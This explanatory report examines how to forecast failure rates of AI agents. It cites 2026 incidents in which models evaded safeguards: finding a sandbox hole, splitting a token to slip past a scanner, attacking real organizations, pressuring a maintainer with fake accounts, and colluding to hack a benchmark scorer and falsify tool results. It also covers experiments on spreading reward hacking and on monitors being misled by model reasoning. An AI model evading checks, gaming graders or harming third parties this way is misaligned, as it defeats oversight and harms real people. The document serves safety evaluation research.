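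OpenAI met this problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access after the model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and submitted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it.

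Logs from the earlier models might have contained many blocked actions, but not the hour of searching, because those models stopped when they were blocked. An agent's actions create the situations it meets next, so its deployment distribution depends partly on the agent.

Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of an unauthorized workaround at each step (an invented figure), the chance of at least one is about 5% over 50 steps and 86% over 2,000. The risk per step may also rise, since OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions. OpenAI advises developers to match their tests to the mix and length of real sessions.

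Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over several weeks. It did not say how many sessions that covered, so readers can't calculate a rate.

Some new situations arise by accident. In 2026 Anthropic found seven test runs in which Claude models had attacked real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The exercises mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within their permitted scope, a combination Anthropic had never tested. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, for a rate of about one run in 69 million.

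That figure is a poor guide to what happens when a model does have internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own hacking tests, with the usual cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures cover different models and severity thresholds, but much of the gap is probably because the dangerous conditions were rare in the 481 million transcripts. The lower figure would no longer apply if developers made those conditions common.

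A developer planning a tool can start with a hypothetical usage model, as aviation engineers do for aircraft not yet in service, and then replace its assumptions with data from a small, closely monitored release. The first users may be unusually careful or expert, so the developer should recalculate the failure rate as access widens.

### Attackers who copy what works

Attackers deliberately choose situations in which the system fails. How often an exploit is used depends on how hard it is to discover until it becomes public, and then on how easy it is to copy.

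Suppose there are 100 attackers for every million conversations, and each is willing to spend an hour trying to get past a safeguard (all numbers are invented). Discovering an exploit takes 50 hours on average, so about 2% of them succeed. Then someone publishes a prompt that works 30% of the time. An attacker who tries it ten times has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, chance of success, if the tries are independent. The table compares three ways of forecasting the number of successful attackers:

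| Forecast | Before publication, per million conversations | After publication, per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency from past traffic | 2 | 2 |
| Model of attacker effort | 2 | 97 |
| Worst case, in which every attacker succeeds | 100 | 100 |

The fixed frequency is accurate until publication and then almost 50 times too low. The effort model can anticipate the jump, but it requires estimates of the number of attackers, how long they will persist and how much work an exploit takes. Red teams can help estimate that work by recording their hours as well as their successes. If a red team works for 1,000 hours without finding an exploit, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours. Attackers with the same skills who together spend 10,000 hours a week could still find up to about 30 exploits a week, and if one of them publishes an exploit,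 other attackers may be able to use it without finding their own.

The worst-case bound does not depend on how hard the attack is, but publication may attract more attackers and raise the bound. For severe harms, it can be more useful to assume that an attack will succeed and to limit the damage it can do. An agent that can refund at most $50 a day per account can lose no more than that, provided the attacker can't change the limit. A limit on damage doesn't show whether a new model is harder to attack, so it can't replace the other two forecasts.

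A sudden rise in failures among nearly identical prompts from many accounts suggests that an exploit is spreading. Nobody can predict when a working exploit will become public, so a developer could publish one forecast for ordinary conditions and another that assumes such an exploit is public.

### Failures that spread between agents

Agents that share information can also copy each other's failures, so a test of 1,000 agents may provide far less information than 1,000 separate tests. The design effect, the correction used earlier for benchmark questions built from one template, also applies here. For m = 1,000 agents and a correlation of r = 0.1 between the outcomes of any two, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × r, or about 101, which leaves an effective sample size of about ten. Even a weak correlation matters because each agent's outcome is linked to 999 others.

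Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is ten, whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 23,000. If the correlation between them is r = 0.1, the chance is about 65% under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for clustered results. A tester who runs the group once will then probably see no failures, but the runs that do contain failures average about 29.

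Testing 100 separate groups of ten agents would give an effective sample size of about 526 at the same correlation. But small groups may not reproduce behavior that emerges only in large ones.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, describes how that isolation failed. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents assigned these tasks noticed other agents' activity in a shared software repository and began using the repository as a message board. One agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face that it had found online. After another shared a reproducible exploit, hundreds of agents dropped other work and joined the attack,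 mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

The share of agents that took part depends on which agents we count:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched (tens of thousands) | About 0.7% to 3.5% |
| About 1,200 agents that used the message board | About 58% |
| 533 agents active on the board before the attack | More than 90% |

None of these is the failure rate of an agent working alone. We should count one incident rather than 700 failures when estimating how often such an attack begins. After a single event, a 95% interval for the expected number of events in a similar period is about 0.03 to 5.6.

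METR also found that agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases it saw were small tests, but a grader that relied on such a transcript could miss a failure.

The incident alone can't show how much the agents influenced one another, because many of those on the board already had a reason to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested for this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

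In other experiments, which changed one thing at a time, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's starting rate was high partly because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, with 59 of 172 agents cheating after seeing one. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

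Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

A simple model of contagion shows how to include this in a forecast. If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

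1 / (1 − R)

when R is below 1. The total is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, it may be limited only by the size of the network. Tests of single agents can estimate the rate of initial failures but not R. Planting a failure in a group, as Vaid did, can estimate R but doesn't reveal how often the first failure occurs in use. A forecast needs both, and the developer has to measure them again if the agents get a new way to communicate.

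### When failure depends on what the model believes

A deeper objection is that a capable model may misbehave only when it believes an opportunity is real. Two situations could then look the same in every recorded detail and still have different failure probabilities. We can include the model's belief in the calculation:

P(failure | scenario) = Σ P(belief | scenario) × P(failure | scenario, belief)

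Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misuses its access in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of the others. If it classifies 20% of tests and 95% of cases in actual use as real, the tests will give a failure rate of 2% on average, no matter how many are run, while the true rate is 9.5%.

Anthropic's investigation of its hacking incidents provides some evidence on how beliefs affect behavior. Researchers cut transcripts off at key moments, edited what the model had seen or reasoned, and let it continue:

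| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside its sandbox in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live | Never continued the attack by its original route |
| Internal research model | None | Stood down within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by calling the environment simulated | Stood down in 0% |
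| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by calling the environment real | Stood down in 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Signs that the company was real | Acted against it in 67%, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner prohibiting access | Acted against it in 23% |

The results for the internal research model support the objection, since inserting one belief moved the outcome from one extreme to the other. But the effect was the opposite of the one in the invented example. The model stopped when its reasoning included the belief that the target was real, so a test it recognized as simulated would overstate its failure rate in real use. Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the target was real. It usually recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it.

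A model's statements about its situation are also an unreliable measure of what drives its behavior. Mythos 5 became much more likely to say that its target might be real without becoming less likely to act. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

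One reply to the objection is that beliefs come from evidence, so tests that reproduce the evidence should reproduce the beliefs. This is a good argument for drawing test contexts from real use, and OpenAI found that tests built this way produced evaluation-awareness rates close to those in live traffic. But the evidence includes the model's own history. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the incident's tool results to be signs of a real system when they saw each result alone. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A test scenario would need to include that history, and testers can't safely recreate an opportunity to attack a real company.

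Testers could instead set the belief themselves and use the worst result as an upper bound. For the internal research model, this bound would be too loose to help much. If its situation arose once in 10,000 tasks, it would contribute anywhere from 0 to 100 failures per million, depending on the belief. Inserting a sentence is also an imperfect way to set a belief, since the model stood down in 5.5% of replays with no sentence inserted and in 14% with a neutral one.

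Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says nothing is real. The incidents support this, because models wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But these rates do not forecast how often the models will take such actions in use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke them and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise outside the simulation.

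Comparisons between models are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time it took over just before the harmful step in the Mythos 5 transcript, but it almost always proceeded from the corresponding point in the internal research model's transcript.

Monitoring real use avoids the problem of simulation, but a monitor can make the same mistaken assumption as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Monitors that judge actions without reading the model's explanation would therefore be a useful check.

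The hardest case is a model that behaves well in every test and acts only on a rare opportunity that it correctly recognizes as real. Until such an opportunity arises, developers can't use a clean record to tell this model from a safe one. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents, which is reassuring about those runs, but replays can start only from behavior that someone has detected. Developers can still reduce the possible harm by restricting what the model can reach, even without knowing what it believes.
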